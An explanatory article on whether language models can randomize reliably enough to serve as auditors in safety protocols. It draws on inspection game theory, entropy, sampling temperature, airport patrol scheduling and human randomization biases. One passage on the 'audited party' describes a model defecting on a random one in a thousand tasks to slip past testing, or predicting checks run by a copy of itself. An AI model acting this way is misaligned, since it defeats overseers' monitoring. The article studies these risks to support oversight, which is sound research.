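# Can language models reliably randomize when safety protocols depend on unpredictability?

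## What makes a choice unpredictable?

Random inspection lets a reviewer supervise more work than they have time to read. Suppose a reviewer can check one task in ten, and a worker will cut corners on any task that is certain to go unchecked. If the reviewer checks every tenth task, the worker does tasks 10, 20 and 30 carefully and skimps on the rest. If the reviewer instead rolls a ten-sided die after each task comes in and checks the task when the die shows a ten, the reviewer's workload stays about the same, but every task has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so the worker can't be certain that any task will go unchecked.

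The reviewer and the worker may both be language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text one fragment at a time. These models already write code, carry out long series of actions on computers and review each other's work. A reviewing model may have to pick which files to open or which actions to examine. Someone could give it a random number tool, but without one it has to choose for itself, and the safety of the arrangement then depends on whether a language model can choose at random. Choosing at random involves several requirements, and a method can meet one of them but fail the others.

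### Frequency, independence and unpredictability

Frequency is the easiest property to check. The *target distribution* is the probability each option should have, here 10% for "check" and 90% for "skip". The 10% is the *audit rate*, the probability that the reviewer inspects a given piece of work. A method gets the frequencies right if its choices settle near these probabilities over a long run. For example, checking every tenth task matches the audit rate exactly.

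An *independent draw* is a choice whose probabilities do not depend on earlier choices. Two events A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). With the die, the reviewer checks both of two given neighbouring tasks with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or one time in a hundred, while a reviewer who follows the every-tenth-task rule never checks two neighbouring tasks.

A choice is unpredictable to an observer if nothing the observer knows, including the method and the full record of past choices, allows a better forecast than the target distribution. The worker who faces the die can still guess "skip" every time and be right nine times in ten, which does no harm because the reviewer intended that rate. But the worker cannot identify a task on which the risk of review is below 10%.

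A fair coin has all of these properties, which is why Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) use it as their benchmark in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*. They wrote it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Engineers outside the United States also follow NIST's guidance on random numbers.

A rule that alternates heads and tails (HTHTHTHT...) matches the coin's even split, but an observer who spots the pattern can predict every later flip. The most basic test in the NIST suite misses this pattern. It counts each head as +1 and each tail as −1, adds them up, and divides the size of the total by the square root of the number of flips. The further the result is from zero, the less plausible a fair coin becomes, and alternation scores exactly zero. Yet two heads in a row never occur under this rule, while independent flips of a fair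 coin produce them with probability 1/4. A test that counts runs (unbroken stretches of the same side) detects the pattern, because 100 alternating flips contain 100 runs, while 100 flips of a fair coin average 50.5, give or take about 5.

A rule that alternates heads and tails is predictable, but the sequence HTHTHTHT doesn't prove that such a rule produced it. A fair coin produces that sequence once in 256 attempts on average, as often as HHTHTTTH or any other sequence of eight flips. Independence is a property of the process that makes the choices, and a short record provides little evidence about it.

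Conscientious reviewers may make a subtler mistake called *quota filling*, in which they use past choices to hit the target frequency exactly and so make the remaining choices predictable. Suppose the reviewer divides the work into blocks of ten and checks exactly one task per block, at a random position. The monthly totals are exactly 10%, but after each check the worker knows that the rest of the block won't be checked. On average, 4.5 tasks in every ten come after the check. If the first nine tasks pass without a check, the worker knows that the tenth will get one.

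### Sequences that pass every test and hide nothing

Computers usually get their random-looking numbers from a *pseudorandom generator*, an algorithm that stretches a short starting value, the *seed*, into a long sequence. A toy version fits on one line. Start from the seed 7, and at each step multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. The numbers run 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7. Write H for 8 or more and T for anything lower, and the result is

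TTHHHTHHHHTTTHTT

The sequence has eight heads, eight tails and seven runs, where a fair coin would average 8.5 runs. It would not stand out among real coin flips, but anyone who knows the seed and the rule can write out the whole sequence in advance.

The choice of test also matters. The same sixteen numbers alternate between even and odd, so a tester who checked parity would see HTHTHTHT again. Rukhin and colleagues point out that infinitely many tests are possible and that no finite set of them is complete.

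Generators in serious use have the same weakness at a larger scale. Python uses the Mersenne Twister, which the Python documentation describes as one of the most extensively tested generators in existence but completely unsuitable for cryptography, because it is deterministic. According to *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026), 624 outputs of 32 bits each reveal enough of the generator's internal state for an observer to compute what comes next without the seed. NIST (2022) applied this lesson to its own test suite when it decided to revise the suite, partly to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators.

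Generators built for security aim at a stricter standard, which names the adversary. NIST's *Recommendation for RBG Constructions* (2025) (an RBG is a random bit generator) considers someone who can carry out 2^w computations and who tries to tell the output of a generator with a security strength of s bits from ideal random bits. That person should succeed with probability no better than

1/2 + 2^(w−s−1) + ε

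where ε is at most 2^−32. With s = 128 and w = 80, the advantage over a blind guess stays below one in four billion. The guarantee holds only while the generator's internal state stays secret. If the state leaks, the adversary can compute the outputs that follow until someone reseeds the generator from a fresh source. So a reviewer who draws the checks from such a generator has met all the requirements, unless the worker can read the seed. When the worker is a software agent on the same machine, that is worth checking.

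### Entropy and min-entropy

Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has 1 bit, and a coin with heads on both sides has none. Security engineers often prefer *min-entropy*, which depends only on the likeliest option:

H_min = −log₂ (largest pᵢ)

NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018) uses min-entropy, H_min, because it is a conservative measure. It reflects the success rate of an attacker who always guesses the most probable outcome, which is 2^(−H_min).

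A loaded die that lands on six half the time and on each other face one time in ten shows why the two measures can differ.

| Device | Entropy (bits) | Min-entropy (bits) | Best guess succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Coin with 90% heads | 0.47 | 0.15 | 90% |
| Fair die | 2.58 | 2.58 | 17% |
| Loaded die | 2.16 | 1.00 | 50% |

The loaded die has more than twice the Shannon entropy of a fair coin, but it is no harder to guess in one try. Min-entropy captures this because it depends only on the probability of the most likely outcome.

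Turan and colleagues define entropy relative to what an observer knows before the outcome. The toy generator's output, TTHHHTHHHHTTTHTT, has 16 bits of entropy for someone who thinks it came from coin flips, 4 bits for someone who knows the rule but not which of the 16 possible seeds started it, and none for someone who also knows the seed.

A choice can serve its purpose without high entropy. The reviewer's choice between "check" and "skip" works with only 0.47 bits, the same as the coin with 90% heads. Checking half of all tasks would produce more entropy but take five times the work. The harm from a bias also depends on the game, because adversaries don't always look for the most likely option. A worker who wants to avoid inspection, for example, looks for the option least likely to be chosen.

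### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the *temperature*, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Suppose only "heads" and "tails" are in play and "heads" has a logit 0.85 higher. At T = 1 the split is 70 to 30. At T = 2 it flattens to about 60 to 40, at T = 0.5 it sharpens to about 85 to 15, and as T approaches zero "heads" wins every time.

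The split between two tokens depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, which equals exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their logits and T is the temperature. In principle, adjusting the temperature can therefore produce any split that favours the token with the higher logit. However, the gap can be too large for this to work in practice. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured gaps above 14 in OpenAI's GPT-4o. At that size, a 70/30 split would need a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

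Up to this point, the same text gives the same logits, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. Chance enters in the next step, when the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of the interval contains it. With a 70/30 split between "heads" and "tails", any number below 0.7 gives "heads". The software then appends the chosen token to the text and the cycle starts again. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this sampling step happens outside the model. A separate program makes the draw, normally using a pseudorandom generator.

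A language model should therefore be able to randomize, because each token is drawn at random. If the network put 10% on "check" and 90% on "skip", the sampler would pick one using those probabilities. Separate calls with the same prompt share no memory, so their choices would be independent. An adversary with a complete copy of the model could compute the 10% but could not predict the draw, as long as the sampler's seed stayed secret and the temperature stayed above zero.

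Reliable randomization depends on the network assigning the right probability to each choice. Gu and colleagues observe that models sample tokens from a vocabulary, which differs from sampling actions from a list. "Move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the model chooses between them when it samples the next one. If the model reasons at length before it answers, the reasoning may already have determined the choice. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) found that ten of eleven models matched none of fifteen target distributions when each call produced a single number.

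Settings outside the network can also distort the odds. Many deployments trim the list of tokens before the draw. *Top-p sampling* keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. Gu and colleagues used the recommended settings of T = 0.6 and p = 0.95 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. If a model's logits encode the reviewer's target perfectly at T = 1, with odds of 9 to 1 against a check, then at T = 0.6 the odds lengthen to about 39 to 1, and the audit rate drops from 10% to 2.5%. If the software then applies top-p after the temperature, as is common, "skip" alone exceeds the 95% threshold, so "check" is discarded and the reviewer never checks anything.

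### Auditor, audited party, player

How much any of this matters, and to whom, depends on the role that the model has.

As an *auditor*, the model chooses what to inspect. Gu and colleagues describe a security agent that must pick one of four servers to inspect on each request, while an attacker watches its choices and targets the server it inspects least. The agent's best strategy is to pick each server with a probability of one quarter. Favoring one server means inspecting another less often, which helps the attacker, so an auditor that cannot randomize weakens the safeguard.

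As an *audited party*, the model does work that someone else checks. Its abilities to predict the checks and to randomize its own behaviour both matter. It may predict the checks rather well if the auditor is a copy of the same model, with the same tendencies. Randomizing could help it hide *defection*, which is deliberate misbehaviour by a model that has the opportunity to behave well or badly. A model that defected on a random one in a thousand tasks could pass a few hundred tests without defecting once and still do damage across millions of tasks. Overseers benefit if the model can't keep its defection rate that low, whereas the same inability to randomize would be a problem in an auditor.

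As a *player*, the model faces an opponent in a game such as rock-paper-scissors, where each side tries to predict the other's moves. It needs a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each action. In rock-paper-scissors, no opponent can exploit a player who chooses each move with probability one third. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites earlier work in which aligned models did worse at such games than their *base models*, the text predictors that *post-training* turns into assistants. Unlike the reviewer with the die, a player also has a reason to depart from equal probabilities, because it can beat an opponent who plays rock too often by playing paper more often.

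## Why must audits and inspections be random, and what does a bias cost?

Game theorists usually introduce randomization with a game called matching pennies. Ann and Bob each hide a penny under one hand, then uncover both. If the coins show the same side, Ann takes Bob's penny, and if they differ, Bob takes Ann's. If Bob can predict Ann's choice, she loses a penny, whether she always shows heads or follows a complicated pattern that he has worked out.

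Suppose Ann shows heads with probability p, and Bob knows p but not the outcome of any particular draw. On average, he gains 2p − 1 pennies a round by always showing tails and 1 − 2p by always showing heads. One of these numbers is positive unless p is exactly one half, in which case Ann breaks even on average whatever Bob does. If she shows heads 60% of the time and he always shows tails, she loses an average of 0.2 pennies a round.

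The *equilibrium mix* in this game is to show each side half the time. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The 0.2 pennies is Ann's *exploitability*, or how much more an opponent who knows her habits gains than if she played the equilibrium mix.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), proved that every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a solution of this kind, provided each player has a finite number of actions. Write u(x, y) for Ann's average payoff when she uses the mix x and Bob uses the mix y. Then

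max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

The left side is the most Ann can secure if Bob learns her mix before picking his. The right side is the least Bob can hold her to if she learns his mix before picking hers. If the players had to make fixed choices, the two sides would be −1 and +1, because whoever reveals a choice first loses the penny. Once they can mix, both sides are zero. So a player with the right mix loses nothing by revealing it, and only the outcome of each draw has to stay secret. This is convenient for a safety protocol, since the party under inspection may well have read it. Whether people play this way, in laboratories or in professional sport, is an empirical question.

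### An inspection game with numbers

An auditor and a worker have partly shared interests, because both would rather have honest work that nobody inspects than a violation that an inspection catches. Game theorists began studying conflicts like this in the 1960s, for arms control. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), shows how the same mathematics applies to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

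Suppose a worker gains 1 from undetected cheating, loses 9 if caught, and gets 0 for honest work. The auditor loses 1 for each inspection and 20 each time cheating goes undetected.

| | Worker complies | Worker cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor inspects | auditor −1, worker 0 | auditor −1, worker −9 |
| Auditor skips | auditor 0, worker 0 | auditor −20, worker +1 |

The auditor and the worker can't both settle on a fixed choice. If the auditor always inspects, the worker complies. Inspections then waste money, so the auditor stops, the worker starts to cheat, and the auditor has a reason to inspect again.

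To find the equilibrium, let p be the audit rate. Cheating on a task brings the worker, on average,

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

which is zero when p is 10%. At that rate, a worker who cheats every time gets away with it nine times on average before an inspection catches it, and the penalty wipes out exactly what those nine successes earned. Now let q be the probability that the worker cheats. An inspection costs the auditor 1 whatever it finds, while skipping costs 20q on average, so the auditor is indifferent when q is 5%.

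In equilibrium, the auditor inspects one task in ten at random and the worker cheats on one in twenty. The worker cheats undetected on 4.5% of tasks. The auditor loses an average of 1 per task, 0.1 from inspections and 0.9 from damage.

Oddly, the audit rate in this solution depends only on the worker's payoffs, and the cheating rate depends only on the auditor's. If the worker gains g by cheating undetected and loses f if caught, the audit rate is g/(g + f). If an inspection costs c and undetected cheating does damage d, the worker cheats with probability c/d. Doubling the cost of an inspection therefore leaves the audit rate at 10% and raises cheating from 5% to 10%. Raising the penalty from 9 to 19 halves the audit rate but doesn't change how often the worker cheats. This happens because each player has to randomize at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between their two options.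 When inspections become more expensive, the auditor will keep inspecting only if there is more cheating to find.

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, found the same pattern in a model of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Taxpayers have either a high or a low income. Some always report it honestly, while others underreport if they expect to gain from it, and the IRS decides whether to audit those who report a low income. If audits become more expensive, evasion rises until the average audit brings in enough to cover its new cost, but each low-income report is as likely to be audited as before. The total number of audits rises because more people report a low income. If taxpayers are risk-neutral and the fine is π times the evaded tax, the IRS audits a fraction 1/(1 + π) of these reports. A fine of nine times the tax gives an audit rate of 10%, as in the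 worker's game.

In the tax model, though, a higher fine reduces evasion as well as audits, because the IRS collects the money and so gains more from catching someone, whereas the auditor in the table gains nothing from the penalty. Details like this can change the answer, and Graetz and his co-authors warn against basing policy on such a simple model.

### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

The auditor can avoid most of the loss by committing to an audit rate before the worker chooses. If the auditor announces a rate of 11% and sticks to it, cheating brings the worker 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 on average, so a worker who calculates this complies every time. The auditor's loss drops from 1 per task to 0.11, even though the audit rate barely changes.

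Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower who knows it picks the best reply. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, credits Michael Maschler with applying the idea to inspections in 1966, under the name "inspector leadership". Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show more generally that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the equilibria of the same game with simultaneous moves.

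Keeping to the rate is the hard part. Once every worker complies, inspections find nothing, and each still costs 1. An auditor who wants to save money will be tempted to skip a few, and a worker who expects this will go back to cheating. Graetz and colleagues leave announced audit policies out of their tax model for this reason. Once tax returns were in, the IRS would have an incentive to depart from its announced policy, and taxpayers would see the announcement as one of many "empty threats". With an automated auditor, this may be easier, since its operators can put the rate into code that runs regardless of what earlier inspections found.

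Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus Flexibility* compares an enforcer who commits first with one who lets the offender move first and then adjusts enforcement to the violations that occur. It finds that committing isn't always better. In the worker's game, though, committing is clearly better for the auditor. If the worker could move first and chose to cheat slightly less than 5% of the time, the auditor's best reply would be to skip every inspection and lose almost 1 per task.

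When an auditor commits to an audit rate, inspecting too little also does far more harm than inspecting too much. An auditor who announces 11% but inspects 13% of tasks wastes 0.02 per task. If the real rate is 9% and the worker has noticed, the worker gains 0.1 on average by cheating, and so cheats every time. The auditor then loses 0.09 per task on inspections and 0.91 × 20 = 18.2 on damage. Real workers probably won't respond so sharply to such a small gain, and an auditor who catches someone would presumably stop trusting them. Even so, an auditor who can only control the rate to within three percentage points should aim for 14% instead of 11%, which adds only 0.03 per task to the loss on inspections.

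### The site with the fewest inspections

An auditor often has to choose where to look, as well as whether to look. Take n sites that are equally valuable to an attacker, and an auditor who can inspect one of them. The attacker knows the inspection probabilities p₁ to pₙ, picks a site, and fails only if the auditor turns up there. The best target is the site with the lowest probability, so the attacker succeeds with probability

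1 − min p

The n probabilities add up to 1, so the lowest can't be more than 1/n. The auditor does best by making them all equal. With four servers, as in the example from Gu and colleagues, equal probabilities leave the attacker with a 75% chance of success, and the chance is higher if they are unequal.

| Inspection probabilities (%) | Entropy (bits) | Informed attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
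| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2.00 | 75% |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 1.85 | 90% |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 1.36 | 90% |
| 34, 33, 33, 0 | 1.58 | 100% |

An auditor who spends 70% of the inspections on a favourite server is as easy to beat as one whose probabilities slope from 40% to 10%, although the first looks far more biased. Both inspect their least-watched server only 10% of the time. If an attacker keeps targeting that server until an inspection catches an attempt, each of these auditors allows nine successful attacks on average, compared with three for the even auditor. The auditor in the last row looks almost fair but never inspects one of the servers, so it never catches an attacker who targets that server.

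An attacker who knows nothing and picks a server at random succeeds 75% of the time against all four auditors. So how much a bias helps an attacker depends on how much the attacker has learned. A few dozen observed inspections are usually enough to tell a server that is inspected 10% of the time from one that is inspected 40% of the time. If the auditor is a language model, an attacker with a copy of it may not need to observe any real inspections, because they can sample as many choices from the copy as they like.

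Some inspection problems don't need randomness. The formula treats an inspection as all or nothing, but an auditor may be able to divide the effort. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses this for two inspected parties, with the International Atomic Energy Agency's work for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind. If each extra unit of effort adds more to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspector should pick one party at random and spend all the effort on it. If each extra unit adds less, the inspector should spread the effort over both parties without randomizing.

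Randomness helps when a brief check of everything would miss most flaws, which may often be true of long and complicated code. Suppose a reviewer has an hour for two files, and a full hour on one file finds a hidden flaw 90% of the time. If the reviewer tosses a coin to choose which file to read, a flaw in either file has a 45% chance of being found. If half an hour is enough to find a flaw 70% of the time, splitting the hour between the files is better. If half an hour finds it only 20% of the time, the coin toss is better.

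### One check in every block of ten

Equal probabilities don't help much if the draws depend on each other. The quota-filling reviewer checks one task at a random position in each block of ten. Every position has the right 10% chance of being checked, but an average of 4.5 tasks come after the check, and the worker can safely cheat on those. If the worker cheats on all of them, then at the prices used above each block costs the auditor 1 for the inspection and 4.5 × 20 = 90 in damage. Ten independent draws at 11% would cost 1.1 on average for inspections and leave no task on which the worker could safely cheat.

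Arms-control inspectors face a version of this problem whenever a treaty grants them a fixed number of visits. Dresher (1962) analysed it for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. One example was a nuclear test ban under which the inspector may examine only a limited number of seismic events. In Dresher's game, the other side can count the visits, so it knows when the inspector has none left.

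Von Stengel generalized Dresher's solution to allow several violations of different value, in a game that ends when the inspector catches one. If the inspector has one inspection for n periods, and the penalty is b times the gain from a violation, the best schedule places the inspection in each of the first n − 1 periods with probability 1/(n + b) and in the last period with the remaining probability. With ten tasks and a penalty of nine times the gain, each of the first nine tasks is inspected with probability 1/19, and the tenth with probability 10/19.

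Delaying the check shortens the stretch after it, when the worker is safe from inspection, from an average of 4.5 tasks to 45/19, or about 2.4. No schedule with exactly one check can push the worker's expected gain lower, so a fixed quota leaves the worker some gain even when the inspector randomizes perfectly. The schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, so the inspector can follow it without knowing how many violations have already gone undetected.

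A drawback of independent draws is that the workload varies. At an audit rate of 10%, about 35% of blocks would get no check and 26% would get two or more. A reviewer with a strict daily limit might therefore prefer a quota of one check per block. This is safe if the reviewer picks the task after the whole block is finished. Everything above assumes that the worker finds out about each check before the next task, but in this case the worker learns nothing in time to use it, so each task carries its full 10% risk.

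### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

When some sites matter more than others, the best inspection probabilities are unequal. Suppose one of the four servers is worth 4 to an attacker and the others are worth 2 each. If the auditor inspects each server 25% of the time, the attacker targets the most valuable one and gains 4 × 0.75 = 3 on average. If the auditor inspects that server 57% of the time and each of the others 14% of the time, the attacker gains about 1.7 on average from attacking any of them. The 14% rate isn't a bias here, because it is part of the target distribution.

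The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this kind of weighted randomization to place vehicle checkpoints on approach roads since August 2007, and to assign dog patrols to terminals since November 2007. Their software, ARMOR, treats the police as the leader in a Stackelberg game, on the assumption that attackers watch the patrols before choosing a target. Pita, Jain and colleagues describe the method in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. The police and the researchers estimate what an attack on each target would be worth to each side, for several types of attacker. A solver uses these estimates to compute the best probabilities for the police to commit to, and the program then draws a schedule from them. For example, if there are two checkpoints for roads A, B and C, and only A and B are important, the solver might give 70% to the pair A and B and 15% to each of the other pairs.

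According to Pita's team, before ARMOR the police alternated checkpoints, so a road with a checkpoint one day had none the next. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) add in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that the order was fixed and repeated. Someone who recorded the locations for long enough could have predicted which road would be guarded on a given date.

The evidence that ARMOR works better comes mostly from calculations. In the game that the solver optimizes, three dog teams with weighted randomization did better than six teams assigned with equal probabilities. On the Friday of the test week, the three teams scored 1.37 and the six teams scored −1.47. It's unsurprising that the three teams scored higher, because the comparison uses the same payoffs that the solver was built to maximize. The size of the gap is more interesting, but it's only as reliable as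 the experts' estimates. To partly check those estimates, the researchers multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The best schedule stayed the same for one and three checkpoints and changed slightly for two.

Taylor and colleagues also report laboratory games in which paid volunteers played attackers and chose which treasure to go for, while pirates, representing the police, defended it. ARMOR's schedules beat equal probabilities in every condition, including those where the volunteers couldn't observe the defence beforehand. This is better evidence because it comes from real people, who don't always choose as the solver assumes, although terrorists may choose differently from volunteers playing for small payments.

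The field data show much less. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, a result the evaluation describes as "not conclusive". There was no comparison with a month of old-style checkpoints, and one would have been hard to interpret because a larger budget had let the police run several checkpoints at once instead of one. The main benefit should be deterrence, but measuring it would require knowing how many attacks were prevented. Switching the system off on some days to see what changes would be impractical and possibly unethical. The case for random patrols at the airport therefore rests on game theory, laboratory experiments and the fact that the earlier schedule was predictable.

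ARMOR also lets officers overrule the draw, for instance when they have intelligence about a particular road. Pita and the other developers warn that using this option often would change the probabilities and undo the solver's work, so the program raises an alert when someone forces an unlikely choice or forbids a likely one. As of 2010, the police had not changed the schedules ARMOR recommended.

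### Why not just inspect the riskiest work?

Many auditors would say that random inspection is wasteful because most work is honest, so most random checks find nothing, and checking suspicious cases first finds more violations for the same effort. Tax theory partly supports this. Reinganum and Wilde argue in *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* that because taxpayers file a return before any audit, the return carries information, and auditing everyone with the same probability may not be optimal. In the tax game described above, the IRS never audits a report of high income, since nobody gains by overstating what they earn.

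In that game the targeting is safe because the untargeted group has nothing to hide. A risk score rarely identifies such a group. Suppose a reviewer can check 150 of 1,000 tasks and picks the 150 with the highest scores. A worker who learns what raises the score can confine every violation to the other 850, where the audit rate is zero, so by the formula 1 − min p the attack always succeeds. If the reviewer instead checks the top 50 and gives each of the other 950 tasks a 10.5% chance of being checked, the expected workload is about the same, and cheating is not worth the risk on any task at the payoffs used above.

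Part of the disagreement is about what inspections are for. If auditors are judged by the number of violations they find per check, targeted checks will nearly always look better than random ones. But Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the ideal scheme as one that induces legal behaviour, and under such a scheme the inspector finds nothing. A minimum rate of random checks that deterred everyone would therefore score terribly by that measure.

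Auditors can't always afford to inspect often enough to deter cheating. The 10% threshold depends on a penalty nine times the gain from cheating. If the penalty only equals the gain, the threshold rises to 50%, and most auditors can't inspect half of everything. Graetz and colleagues point out that when the IRS can afford only a fixed number of audits, each evader's risk falls as more people evade, because the same audits have to cover more suspicious returns.

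A minimum rate of random audits is worth having even if it is too low to deter anyone. An auditor who examines only suspicious returns learns nothing about the others, and so can't tell whether the targeting works. As of 1986, the IRS examined a randomly selected group of returns line by line under its Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program. It used the results mainly to build and refine the rules for choosing which other returns to audit, though politicians and researchers also used them to estimate total evasion. The results understated evasion by people who managed to hide cash income from the auditor, and generally missed people who had never filed a return.

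## How well do people randomize?

Psychologists have studied this question since the early 1950s, mostly by asking volunteers to imitate a random process. A volunteer might call out digits as if drawing numbered slips from a hat and putting each one back, or write down heads and tails as if tossing a coin. The volunteer gets no feedback during the task, and afterwards the experimenter checks the sequence for patterns that a random process would not produce.

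*Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (Wagenaar, 1972) reviewed 15 experiments in which people tried to produce random sequences, making 20 to 2,520 choices from 2 to 26 options. Almost all found systematic departures from randomness. In the one exception, people stamped an X or an O on cards. Wagenaar suspected that bored volunteers saved effort by keeping the same stamp in hand, which would have cancelled out their usual tendency to switch.

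### Too many switches

That tendency is called *over-alternation*, which means switching between options more often than independent draws would. A sequence of n choices with r runs contains r − 1 switches in n − 1 steps, so its alternation rate is

(r − 1)/(n − 1)

The alternation rate, the fraction of adjacent symbol pairs that differ, averages 0.5 for a fair coin. *Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997) collected nine results from studies in which people produced two-symbol sequences or grids, and the average rates ran from 0.56 to 0.63. In one of these studies, volunteers had to use each symbol exactly 20 times in 40 choices. Shuffling 20 red and 20 black cards gives a rate of about 0.51, but the volunteers' rate was 0.61. A minority of people usually repeat symbols too often instead.

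Switching 60% of the time instead of 50% makes long streaks much less common. A fair coin produces an average of 1.5 runs of six or more in 100 flips, while someone who switches 60% of the time, whatever came before, produces about 0.6. An opponent who always bets on a switch will be right 60% of the time, yet this habit lowers the entropy of each choice, given the one before it, only from 1 bit to 0.97.

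People also prefer too many switches when they judge sequences made by someone else. In an earlier study by Falk, volunteers rated sequences of 21 symbols, and the ratings peaked at an alternation rate of 0.6. Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar (1991) write in *The perception of randomness* that people see clumps or streaks in truly random series. Falk and Konold also cite an experiment in which people judged strings written by humans to be random more often than strings from a random source. Anyone who draws up inspection schedules with dice but rejects those that seem too streaky therefore puts back the bias that the dice removed.

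### Digits, cycles and the number seven

Other habits appear when there are more than two options. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* describes the usual ones. People avoid repeating an item immediately, run up or down familiar series such as 4, 5, 6, and cycle, which means favouring items they haven't used for a while. Cycling is a mild form of quota filling, because the person uses past choices to keep the counts even.

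The most obvious flaw in people's attempts to randomize is that they repeat themselves too rarely. In one experiment in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2024), volunteers learned a small set of syllables and then tried to recite them in random order. They repeated the previous syllable 4% of the time, compared with 15% in shuffled versions of their own sequences. An inspector with this habit would rarely visit the same site twice in a row, so the safest place to cheat would be the site just inspected.

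To measure how far these habits give people away, Angelike and Musch (2025), in *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, used data from 830 people who each clicked 200 digits from 1 to 9 on a keypad, at one digit every 1.5 seconds. In one version of their model, the probability that the next digit is i is

pᵢ = exp(εrᵢ + δdᵢ + β log₂ gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(εrⱼ + δdⱼ + β log₂ gⱼ)

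Here rᵢ is 1 if i was the last digit chosen and 0 otherwise, dᵢ is the distance between i and the last digit, and gᵢ is the number of turns since the person last chose i. The parameters ε, δ and β describe the person's habits, and all three are zero for someone who chooses evenly and independently. A negative ε means the person avoids repeats, and a positive β means they tend to cycle through the digits. If β is 0.69, the last term makes a digit last chosen eight turns ago four times as likely as one last chosen two turns ago.

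Blind guessing would predict the next digit correctly 11.1% of the time. An older model, which used only the previous digit, was correct 14.09% of the time. The new distance and cycling terms raised this to 26.48%, mostly because of cycling. Much of people's predictability therefore depends on choices before their last one, and a test that compares only neighbouring choices will miss it.

The habits also differ from person to person. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021) compared digit sequences from 115 people and tried to tell whether two sequences came from the same person. With 300 digits, their measure rated a same-person pair as more similar than a different-person pair about 96.5% of the time. The patterns stayed constant over a week. An opponent who has watched a particular inspector therefore knows more about that inspector's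 habits than they could learn from general psychology.

People also have favourites, even when they choose only once. *Special Number or a Mere Numerical Array?* gave Japanese participants ten alternatives and found that they favoured 7, as people in many earlier studies had. The paper's explanation is that 7 is a lucky number in Japan. It also found that people chose repeated digits, such as 111 or 222, no more often than chance.

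### Why do people switch too often?

One explanation is that people misunderstand chance. They expect even a short stretch of coin flips to resemble the long-run average, so after HHH a tail seems overdue. The main evidence is that people make the same mistake when they judge sequences as when they produce them. Falk and Konold cite moderate correlations between the same people's responses to different randomness tasks, although Wiegersma found weak correlations or none.

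People's idea of chance may also be more reasonable than it looks. In ten flips of a fair coin, HHHH and HHHT each occur the same number of times on average. But occurrences of HHHH can overlap, so they are concentrated in fewer sequences. The chance of seeing HHHH at least once is 25%, compared with 41% for HHHT. Someone who has mostly seen short sequences of flips would therefore be right to think HHHH is less likely to appear. *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* compares human sequences with those of a fair coin over short windows and finds them remarkably similar. This may well explain why people avoid long streaks. An inspector who does so is still predictable, though, because an opponent who has just seen HHH can guess that T is more likely to come next.

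People are also slow to correct the mistake through experience. *Why Are People Bad At Randomness* (2013) attributes this partly to the mathematics of the problem, which would make it hard for any observer. An ideal statistician trying to tell a person who switches 60% of the time from a fair coin needs to see about 150 of the person's choices, on average, before the odds favour the right answer by 20 to 1, and few people ever study a sequence that long.

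A different explanation blames limited memory. Suppose someone tries to keep heads and tails balanced but can only keep track of the last few choices. If a window holds k heads and k tails in random order, two neighbouring choices in it differ with probability

k/(2k − 1)

If a sequence of coin flips has equal numbers of heads and tails in random order, the expected rate of alternation between neighboring flips is 2/3 for a window of four flips, 0.6 for a window of six and 0.53 for a window of twenty. The psychologist Yaakov Kareev argued along these lines that a shorter memory makes people alternate more. A window of six gives the rate that most studies find.

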